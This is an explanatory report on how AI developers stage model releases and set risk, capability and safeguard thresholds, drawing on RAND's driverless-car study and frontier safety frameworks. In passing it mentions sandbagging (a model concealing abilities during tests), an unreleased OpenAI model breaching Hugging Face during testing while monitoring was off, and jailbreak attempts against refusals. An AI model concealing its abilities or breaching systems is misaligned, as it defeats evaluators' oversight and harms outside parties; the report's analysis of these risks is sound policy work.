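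A developer can also offer the model on its own servers first and decide about the weights later. Economists call the advantage of keeping such a choice open "option value". Suppose the three scenarios are equally likely and an irreversible full release today has the results in the first table. Its expected value is $60 million. If the developer instead waits until it knows which scenario is true, and releases only in A and B, it earns $460 million in A and $220 million in B, after subtracting the $100 million that the delay costs, and nothing in C. The expected value of waiting is about $227 million, which is about $167 million more than releasing now.

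Waiting is less valuable in practice because real tests would not identify the scenario with certainty. If the developer learns nothing in the meantime, the delay only postpones the benefits of release. Waiting also achieves less if a competitor is about to publish a similar model.

Access through a developer's servers is not fully reversible either, because criminals who have found a flaw with the model's help still know about it after losing access. Cutting off their access can prevent further discoveries, so the figure for staging in Scenario C depends on how quickly the developer notices the problem and acts.

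### Robust decision making and adaptive planning

Three scenarios are enough to show how the rules work, but real releases involve many more uncertainties. Robust decision making is a method of searching for an option that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the method's aim as producing better decisions instead of better predictions.

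Analysts first list the options and the uncertain quantities. They then run a model hundreds or thousands of times with different combinations of values, and look for the conditions under which each option fails. In an early study of climate policy, researchers compared carbon taxes and technology subsidies in 1,611 futures. All matched economic history from 1950 to 2000, but their projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. A combination of taxes and subsidies performed well across the futures.

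For the invented model, the developer could define an acceptable result as a regret of no more than $150 million. Staging meets this standard in all three scenarios, full release meets it in two, and holding back meets it in none. The developer could then vary the result of staging in Scenario C. With the other figures unchanged, staging has the lowest maximum regret unless its loss there exceeds $560 million. The developer could therefore investigate whether it can withdraw access before the loss grows that large.

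The method grew out of an argument at RAND, a US research organization, about computer models of combat. When Britain and Argentina went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged RAND's modellers to predict the course of the war. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody trusted. Such a model can still help people compare plans, as in the voice-model example, but if every run leaves out the same important mechanism, adding more runs won't correct the error.

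Adaptive planning adds instructions for changing the plan. Planners identify the assumptions a plan depends on, choose signs that would show an assumption failing, and decide beforehand how to respond to them. The staged plan for the invented model depends on the developer noticing that the safeguards have failed. The plan might name repeated successful requests for attack code as a sign, and suspension of the affected function as the response. It could also include precautions that help even if the sign comes too late, such as warning software companies about the flaws the model has already found. Deciding this before release matters because, afterwards, customers will depend on the model and the developer will have a financial reason to dismiss the signs.

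### RAND's study of driverless cars

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared release rules for driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). Under the most permissive rule, consumers could buy the cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. The stricter rules required them to be 75 or 90 per cent safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) presents a model that projects the number of deaths each year with and without driverless cars. The model does not predict how quickly these cars will spread or improve. Users enter assumptions about both, as well as about traffic growth, the safety of ordinary cars and whether driverless cars already on the road can receive upgrades.

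RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) examined 500 scenarios for introducing autonomous vehicles. Introducing the cars early saved more lives in most scenarios in the near term, and in all of them in the long term. In one scenario, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers, and are about 90 per cent safer by 2035. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars. People adopt these cars faster, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

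The long-term result depends on the researchers' assumption, common to all 500 scenarios, that cars improve mainly by driving more miles, so wide use makes them safer sooner. If developers could make the same progress with small fleets or simulations, waiting would do less harm. Kalra also acknowledged that a backlash against a single crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life over time. She thought the right point to release the cars was probably somewhere between when they are slightly better than the average driver and when they are nearly perfect.

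There was also no accepted method for establishing, before a car was widely used, that it was 10 per cent safer. An earlier RAND commentary, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), had likewise warned against waiting for perfection. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a robotics company, and had worked on Google's driverless cars, but said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the report.

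Later safety data for the cars are encouraging. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project and runs driverless taxis, reports that its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The comparison excludes freeways and adjusts for the areas where Waymo drives most.

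The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion from a smaller sample. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers, counting crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the reduction ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but Waymo's cars did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small.

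Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old, is misleading. They think the accident figures mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. Their objection matters for judging Waymo's software, but it matters less for deciding whether its cars would make the roads safer than they are now.

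The evidence on RAND's comparison of release rules is more mixed. Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes is larger than the 75 per cent required by one of the stricter rules, yet the company has only about 4,000 cars. This suggests that developers can make large safety gains without selling cars to millions of people. But Google's project began in 2009, and we cannot tell from the data whether a wider release would have produced the same gains sooner. The data also cover only Waymo, because mileage figures were not available for other companies (Claims Journal, *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026).

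The data also do not establish the effect on deaths, which is what RAND projected. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo has not driven far enough to analyse fatal crashes separately. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, and more than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. At that rate, 271 million miles would result in only about three deaths, too few for a reliable comparison.

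Waymo's service is also easier to withdraw than a car a consumer has bought. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, as the news site tucson.com reported in *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. It could keep operating on other streets.

### The objection that regret depends on the list

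Regret measures each option against the best one on the list, so adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the developer of the invented model also considers publishing the weights, after which it could no longer withdraw access. Publishing would bring $1,400 million in Scenario A, nothing in Scenario B and a loss of $2,000 million in Scenario C. Its largest regret is $2,200 million, so the developer rejects it. But adding it to the list raises the regret of staged release in Scenario A to $970 million, while the largest regret of full release remains $900 million. The rule now selects full release over staged release, although the results of both are the same as before.

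Leaving out a scenario also affects the result. Without Scenario C, full release has the smallest maximum regret, at 30, compared with 130 for staging and 560 for holding back. A developer that wants to release the model therefore has a reason to call Scenario C implausible, just as an opponent has a reason to add a catastrophic scenario.

Defenders of minimax regret can reply that other rules also depend on the choice of scenarios. Leaving a scenario out of an expected-value calculation is equivalent to giving it a probability of zero, and adding a single catastrophic scenario can decide which option has the best worst outcome. But this reply doesn't address the problem that adding an option can change how minimax regret ranks the existing ones, because a new option leaves their expected values and worst outcomes unchanged.

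A developer can limit both problems by listing only options it would seriously consider, fixing the list before calculating anything, and letting outsiders propose scenarios. It should also check the result against other rules. In the reversible example, staging still has the best worst-case outcome after the developer adds publishing the weights to the list, so the switch to full release looks like a quirk of minimax regret. When access cannot be withdrawn, the rules disagree even if the list stays the same, and the developer still has to argue about how likely Scenario C is.

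Testing more scenarios does not make up for leaving out an option. RAND examined 500 scenarios, but each of its three release rules opened the market to consumers at a single level of safety. None provided for a city-by-city release with a fleet the company could recall, which is closer to what Waymo did.

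## Setting the thresholds

To stage the invented model's release, the developer has to decide beforehand which results allow the next stage to begin and which stop it.

### Four kinds of threshold

A developer can set a threshold for a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, the strength of its safeguards, or harm that has already happened.

| Kind | What it measures | When it can give warning | How it can mislead |
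|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the model can do, usually with its safeguards switched off | During training, before outsiders have access | Testers may fail to bring out a skill, or the skill may matter less outside the test |
| Risk | The estimated probability and size of the harm | Before release, once a scenario model exists | The estimate may be wrong, or the developer may pick assumptions that lower it |
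| Safeguard strength | How much effort people need to get harmful help from the protected model | Before release, once the safeguards are ready | Attackers may find a method the testers did not try |
| Observed harm | Losses or incidents that have occurred | After a stage has opened | Victims may hide attacks, and some harm appears late |

Capability thresholds give the earliest warning, but as the three scenarios for the invented model showed, the harm also depends heavily on the safeguards.

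A capability threshold is more useful when the developer pairs it with a safeguard threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes such a pair as an if-then rule. If a key risk indicator reaches its threshold, a measure of how well the safeguards work must reach its own threshold, and the developer pauses until it does. The developer also has to keep retesting the safeguards, because attackers can find new methods even if the model stays the same.

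A threshold for observed harm doesn't depend on anyone's prediction, but it reacts slowly and can reveal a disaster more easily than a moderate increase in risk. In the invented example, criminals succeed about 10 times a year without the release, or two or three times in three months. Even if everyone had access, a 50% increase would add only about one successful attack in three months, which nobody could distinguish from chance. Scenario C would produce about 19 in the same period, which would stand out if the victims reported them.

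### Using a limit on risk to set a limit on capability

A capability threshold can be precise and still arbitrary, because it doesn't set a limit on the harm the developer will accept. Other industries often set that limit directly. Under US aviation rules, for example, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

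In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that risk thresholds are in theory the ideal basis for deciding whether to release a model, because risk is what people ultimately care about. But estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for developers to base the decision on them alone. Capabilities are easier to measure, so Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds.

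The developer or a regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Risk modellers then trace how an AI model's capabilities could lead to harm and work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. This level becomes the capability threshold, and the same analysis shows which safeguards would bring the risk back down. When the developer tests a new model, it compares the results with the threshold instead of estimating the risk from scratch.

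An advantage of this order is that the developer has to decide how much risk is acceptable before it knows which answer would let it release its model. A risk limit can also keep safeguards consistent, so that the developer doesn't spend heavily on a small danger while neglecting a larger one. It also doesn't lock the developer into particular safeguards that may soon be out of date.

The main objection is that a developer under pressure could produce an artificially low risk estimate. Using the estimate only to set a capability threshold does not remove this problem, because a modeller who underestimates the harm will set the threshold too high. But it allows the developer to publish the estimate, and critics to challenge it, before there is a finished model to release. Koessler and colleagues also want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, and they consider regulators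 the most legitimate bodies to set them. This makes sense because the victims of an attack have no say in the developer's decision.

Koessler and colleagues give a more limited role to compute thresholds, which apply to the amount of computation used in training. They recommend using these thresholds only as a first filter to find models that need closer examination. Developers can measure the amount of computation easily and predict it early, but it is a poor proxy for risk.

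Suppose the invented developer and its regulator agree that the release may add less than $100 million of harm a year. The baseline of $200 million, with 5 per cent of attempts succeeding, may therefore rise to $300 million, which is 15 successful attacks at $20 million each. If the number of attempts stays at 200 a year, the highest acceptable chance of success is

15 ÷ 200 = 7.5%

This leaves no room for error, so the developer adds a safety margin. It permits only half of the rise from 5 to 7.5 per cent, which gives a threshold of 6.25 per cent and an expected increase in harm of $50 million. The developer has to choose the size of this margin because the model does not determine it. A larger margin would protect against larger errors but delay more of the benefits.

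The margin covers a doubling of the harm per attack but only a modest rise in the number of attempts. If each successful attack cost $40 million instead of $20 million, a success rate of 6.25 per cent would add exactly $100 million of harm, which is the limit. At the same success rate and the original $20 million per attack, criminals could make 240 attempts a year before total harm reached $300 million. In Scenario B they make 300, and the release would add $175 million of harm even if the developer kept to its threshold. With that many attempts, the limit would allow no rise in the success rate. The developer therefore needs to set a lower threshold, or a separate one for signs that criminals are attacking more often.

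### Measuring what attackers could achieve

The developer can't observe the criminals' success rate, especially before they have access to the model, so it has to use a key risk indicator instead.

It could pay testers to break into copies of company networks. Suppose they succeed in 20 per cent of attempts without the new model. If the model raises the criminals' and the testers' success rates by the same proportion, the threshold of 6.25 per cent corresponds to a test result of 25 per cent, and the limit of 7.5 per cent corresponds to 30 per cent.

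Chance affects any such test. If the testers succeed in 25 of 100 attempts with the model, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 34 per cent. The upper figure corresponds to a success rate of 8.5 per cent for criminals and $140 million of added harm. The developer would need nearly 300 attempts to bring the upper figure down to about 30 per cent, even if it knew exactly how often the testers succeed without the model.

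More attempts would not correct a wrong assumption about how the test relates to real crime. Suppose a model makes testers 25 per cent more successful but makes criminals 60 per cent more successful. The criminals' success rate would then rise to 8 per cent, and the release would add $120 million of harm. This could happen if the testers were already good at the steps that criminals find hard. The testers may also have only a few days to learn how to use the model, while criminals can take months. A model might also conceal its abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

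The indicator's meaning also depends on whether the safeguards are on during testing. If they are off, it measures the model's capability, while if they are on, it measures the capability that remains available to attackers, which is closer to the risk. A developer can use both tests, and require strong safeguards only if the model exceeds the threshold without them.

The uncertainty matters most when a result is close to the threshold. The developer can treat a model as crossing the threshold unless the evidence rules this out, which makes missed dangers less likely but false alarms more common. OpenAI took this approach to Astra, then an upcoming model, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused work on Astra, and further tests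 led it to rate the model Critical in September.

### How developers define their thresholds

Developers usually define their cyber thresholds in words, not as a success rate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, even if it has tools and access to help it.

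The two levels also differ in when safeguards must be ready. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a model at the High level needs them before deployment, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development. An internal advisory group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

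*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High threshold vague and objects that AI could greatly help human attackers long before it automates their work. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to limit harm. In the invented example, a model could raise the criminals' success rate from 5 to 15 per cent while they still did much of the work. The critique also describes the Critical threshold as extremely high, but by OpenAI's own assessment, its models reached it less than a year and a half later.

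A model rated Critical can still be released. In November 2026 OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits software flaws and which OpenAI had also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Researchers also used the model to find 81 flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla classified as high severity. These figures illustrate the level better than its definition does, although most of them come from OpenAI, which sells the model.

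Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its policy, starts by listing catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. It then identifies specific ways each outcome could happen and the abilities that would make them possible. A model's rating depends on how much it would contribute to one of these paths to catastrophe. The ratings are critical, high, and moderate or lower. Meta usually tests the model without its safeguards first, and before deployment it assesses the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

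Meta's approach is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend, since the harm determines which abilities matter. But its central test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, which leaves much to judgement. Meta also has no fixed set of tests for every model, because it argues that tests have to change as abilities do. That is reasonable, but it makes ratings harder for outsiders to predict. Meta compares each model with a group of similar ones. Such a group may not exist for a model with unprecedented abilities, and in that case Meta plans separate exercises to look for new risks. The same two executives assign the rating and can approve the deployment.

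Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its cyber level refers to additional expected harm at a severe scale, so it combines a capability threshold with a risk threshold, but gives no number. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around roadmaps for future safety work and reports on risk. A report can explain a judgement more fully than a rating can, but it gives outsiders less to check if nobody has stated beforehand which findings would stop a release.

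### SaferAI's assessment of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 such policies for SaferAI to check how much they commit developers to, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic received the highest score, 34 per cent, and the AI company Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Developers often write that they "may consider" a serious step, such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". A developer that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. Several frameworks measure risk relative to what competitors have already released, so if one developer lowers its standards, the others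 can follow without breaking their own rules.

Most developers also scored near zero on finding previously unknown risks, which is particularly important for unprecedented systems. Thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks will not stop a model that is dangerous in another way. SaferAI found few independent checks on how developers apply the thresholds. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero.

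Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do, so the scores don't measure how safe the companies are. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The criteria come from a proposal by SaferAI's Siméon Campos and colleagues, and Campos also worked on the assessment. A different standard could have produced higher scores, and industries with decades of accident data can write more exact rules than AI companies can. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026.

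These objections apply less to Stelling and colleagues' comparison between developers. A company that adopted the best practices found in the 12 frameworks would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Most developers could therefore be more specific without inventing anything new. The largest gap was in governance, which includes audits and clear responsibility for decisions. Neither of these depends on solving difficult problems in AI research.

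### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

Each developer's framework has its own tests and definitions, so outsiders can't easily tell whether two companies apply the same standard. In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most abilities of modern AI come from training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that progress in prediction is therefore the key to understanding progress in AI.

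Perplexity measures how surprised a model is by real data. A language model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually follow received the probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(log *q*₁ + … + log *q*ₙ) ÷ *n*

and perplexity is the exponential of this number. Suppose a text has two tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 50 and 12.5 per cent. Its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower values mean better predictions.

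OpenAI published its models' log-perplexity on a sample of its own code held out from training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics when log-perplexity reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the models that produced those results.

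OpenAI's leaders took up the idea on 30 November. The company now proposes a series of capability thresholds that developers could cross only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. It wants the first threshold's requirement to focus on monitorability, or how reliably people or other systems can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI chose monitorability because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

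A perplexity threshold would be a capability threshold that gives very early warning, since developers can measure perplexity before they turn a model into a product. Unlike a compute threshold, it also captures improvements that let developers train a better model with the same amount of computation. But the score does not show which abilities a model has. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. A developer could use such a threshold to decide when to look for new dangers, but would need other tests to find them.

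Pachocki acknowledges several other limits, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. One is that scores from different developers are hard to compare, because developers train and test their models on different data. Developers also divide text into tokens differently. If one model's total surprise at a text is 100 over 100 tokens, its log-perplexity is 1. Another model with the same total surprise over 125 tokens scores 0.8, although it predicts the text no better.

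Microsoft got around this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample, using the same division into tokens. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had to give Microsoft access to the sample. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that comparisons across the industry might instead divide the total surprise by the length of the text in bytes, which does not depend on how the text is divided into tokens. Developers would still need to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

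A perplexity threshold can also miss abilities that a model gains after its initial training. Models often solve harder problems if they first write out a chain of reasoning, but this does not reduce their perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's own figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and longer reasoning. A perplexity threshold would have missed most of that progress. Agreeing to such a threshold would also give developers a reason to put more effort into the methods it doesn't count.

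*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that lower perplexity doesn't always mean a more accurate model, even for prediction itself. Suppose two models repeatedly choose between two options. The first always gives the right option a probability of 60 per cent, so it is always correct, and its perplexity is about 1.67. The second gives the right option 99 per cent in nine cases out of ten but only 40 per cent in the tenth, which it gets wrong. Its perplexity is still only about 1.11, because it is so confident in the other nine.

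Successive thresholds would also be hard to space. Nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach, since some of what people write is unpredictable. Pachocki expects that near this minimum, smaller reductions in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability. Equally spaced thresholds could then allow much larger increases in ability at the later steps.

The proposal is not yet an if-then commitment. OpenAI hasn't proposed where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Pachocki mentions a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning as a possible milestone, but he doesn't specify how to measure it, according to a Reuters report relayed by International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI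 Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

### When developers change their own thresholds

Developers can rewrite their frameworks whenever they choose, and they sometimes need to because tests become too easy and new dangers appear. But a developer has the strongest motive to loosen a threshold when one of its models is about to cross it.

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones continue and set the pace of development, which could leave the world less safe.

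Critics can reply that the exception applies when the pledge matters most, because developers are under the greatest pressure to cut corners when none of them has a significant lead. If every developer adopted the same exception, none would have to stop first. Anthropic's argument is stronger if its competitors would continue anyway, and weaker if its example might persuade them or their governments to act. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called "a real competitive cost". This shows that a developer can stop while its rivals continue, but OpenAI chose when to stop and for how long, and a pledge is meant to limit that choice.

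OpenAI's changes are harder to classify as tightening or loosening. Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the same revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a company can strengthen its rules for some risks while dropping others.

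OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety rules on 18 August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the rewrite to Astra's possible Critical rating and to another unreleased OpenAI model's breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI said that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building.

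The breach supports that explanation. It happened during testing, so a threshold that applied only to release would have come too late. OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on the model because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. A rule that requires a safeguard only once the developer expects a dangerous ability will fail if the developer underestimates the model. OpenAI has since made the monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing a model with a known one is easier than predicting a specific dangerous skill.

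OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by the end of November 2026. It was still using the Critical level when it released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes some changes in practice, including safety cases and a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and then to outside customers. It also states that the company's advisory group "may" review these decisions, the kind of wording SaferAI criticized. Until OpenAI publishes the new framework, outsiders can't tell whether its thresholds have become stricter.

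Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They argue that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a weaker standard unless developers log changes and the reasons for them. A log would be more informative if the developer also showed how its most recent models would have fared under both the old and new rules.

Developers could also agree not to apply a looser threshold to a model they have already tested. Suppose testers using the invented model succeed in 27 per cent of their attempts, above the threshold of 25 per cent. The developer may have good reason to think that 28 per cent would be safe, but it should use the new figure only for later models, or let independent reviewers decide. It could tighten a threshold at once but announce any loosening several months ahead, so that critics have time to respond.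 These rules would sometimes delay a harmless release because of a faulty test. Such delays are easier to justify before publishing a model's weights than before a small release stage that the developer can end.

An exception that lets a developer set a threshold aside because of competition needs conditions, or a rumour about a competitor would be enough to invoke it. The rules could require the developer to name the rival system and publish evidence that it poses a similar risk, and the exception could expire after a few months.

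A developer can repeal rules of this kind as long as its framework is voluntary. Legal penalties would make repeal harder, but they could also lead developers to promise less, because a company that promises to act "as appropriate" has less to fear from penalties than one that commits to a specific figure such as 6.25 per cent. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as a violation.

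## Dividing the release into stages and limiting their length

Besides setting thresholds, the developer has to decide what each stage will allow and how long it will last. The table gives an invented example of how the developer might widen access to the hypothetical model that finds software flaws.

| What changes | First stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | 100 vetted security teams | Anyone who opens an account |
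| Functions | The model finds flaws but refuses to write attack code | It also writes attack code for customers who prove that they own the software |
| Amount of use | Each team may scan ten programs a day | No daily limit |
| Safeguards | Staff review every suspicious request | Automatic filters decide most cases |
| Weights | They stay on the developer's servers | The developer decides separately whether to publish them |

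A developer can loosen one of these while keeping another tight. It can offer a model to millions of people but reserve one dangerous function for a few, or apply stricter safeguards to some users than to others. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

Usage limits matter because attackers can try again. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that used tricks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a nearly 60 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other filters behind the model's refusals, but a limit on attempts still slows attackers.

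Access can also differ in depth. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish three levels for outside evaluators. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access includes the weights, the training data and the development documents. Deeper access allows better tests but makes it easier for someone to steal the model. A developer may therefore give its first few evaluators much deeper access than any later customer will have, so access does not have to deepen as the release reaches more people.

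### Responsible Access Policies

Most frontier safety frameworks give a model one rating for each type of risk, although the risk depends on who uses the model and how. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) found that developers made access decisions ad hoc and with little evidence. For instance, OpenAI's framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but did not explain who would count as trusted.

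Kembery and Reed propose that developers publish Responsible Access Policies. The developer first tests what the model can do under each "access style", such as chatting with it, training it further or downloading its weights. It then assesses groups of users, such as research organizations, governments and the public, by their goals, skill, time and resources. Finally, the developer enters the results in a matrix of access styles and user groups and makes a separate decision for each combination.

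The policy also states in advance what evidence would lead the developer to extend access ("roll forward") or withdraw it ("roll back"), and who is accountable for the decision. The developer promises not to offer any access style without a safety case, and to review its decisions as the technology and its uses change. Kembery and Reed suggest a sustained trial on the developer's own servers, under close monitoring, when the evidence is unclear. They advise particular caution with published weights.

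For the invented model, such a matrix could let security teams request attack code but let the public only check its own programs for flaws. The developer would have to define "security team" precisely enough that an outsider could tell if the developer admitted someone who did not qualify.

The proposal sets out a procedure but does not specify how long a "sustained" trial should last or how much evidence is enough. Kembery and Reed also expect developers to find it difficult to model malicious users with different resources. The matrix can mislead developers if a criminal steals a security team's password or a legitimate user passes on the model's output, because the harm then comes from a group the developer thought it had excluded.

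They also worry about too much caution, because restrictions can delay safety research, prevent useful applications and concentrate power over advanced AI among the few who have access. A developer may profit from a permissive policy, and its competitors may suffer from a strict one, so publishing the reasons for each decision at least lets outsiders see which drawbacks the developer considered.

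### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic has mainly varied who gets access and which functions they receive. In April 2026 it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a restricted group. In June it released two versions of its next model. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants FAA-style testing for frontier AI releases*, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available but restricted access to Claude Mythos 5, which had advanced abilities for both cyber defence and attack. Anthropic updated both lines in the following months.

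Splitting a model in this way gives the public most of its benefits early. But users who defeat the public version's safeguards may get some of the abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for the restricted version.

On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Customers kept their access to existing models.

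Anthropic's pause on releases has a condition for ending but no end date. Johnson's article gives the impression that the pause will last six weeks, but *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) attach that figure to a separate decision to postpone the initial training of Anthropic's next model from November to January. Anthropic will postpone the training further if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security, so this delay has a minimum length and a review at the end. Amodei's description of the condition for ending the release pause mentions a standard but doesn't give a score, so an outsider cannot tell how close Anthropic is to meeting it.

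Anthropic does not appear to have published a scenario model for any of these steps, though its reasoning resembles the reasoning behind one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster and argues that the danger of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them. A scenario model would also project the harm with the present classifiers and with better ones, so that readers could judge how much improvement would justify ending the pause.

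### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra

OpenAI documented the stages of Astra's release in more detail. The first restrictions applied to its own staff, weeks before any customer had access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the restrictions on training, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* gives the order in which customers got access. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* covers the later release of Terra, a cheaper model for routine computer work.

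| Date in 2026 | Stage | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses internal work on Astra that lacks stricter security | The work must meet the new security requirements | Some work resumes, but much of it is still on hold on 18 August |
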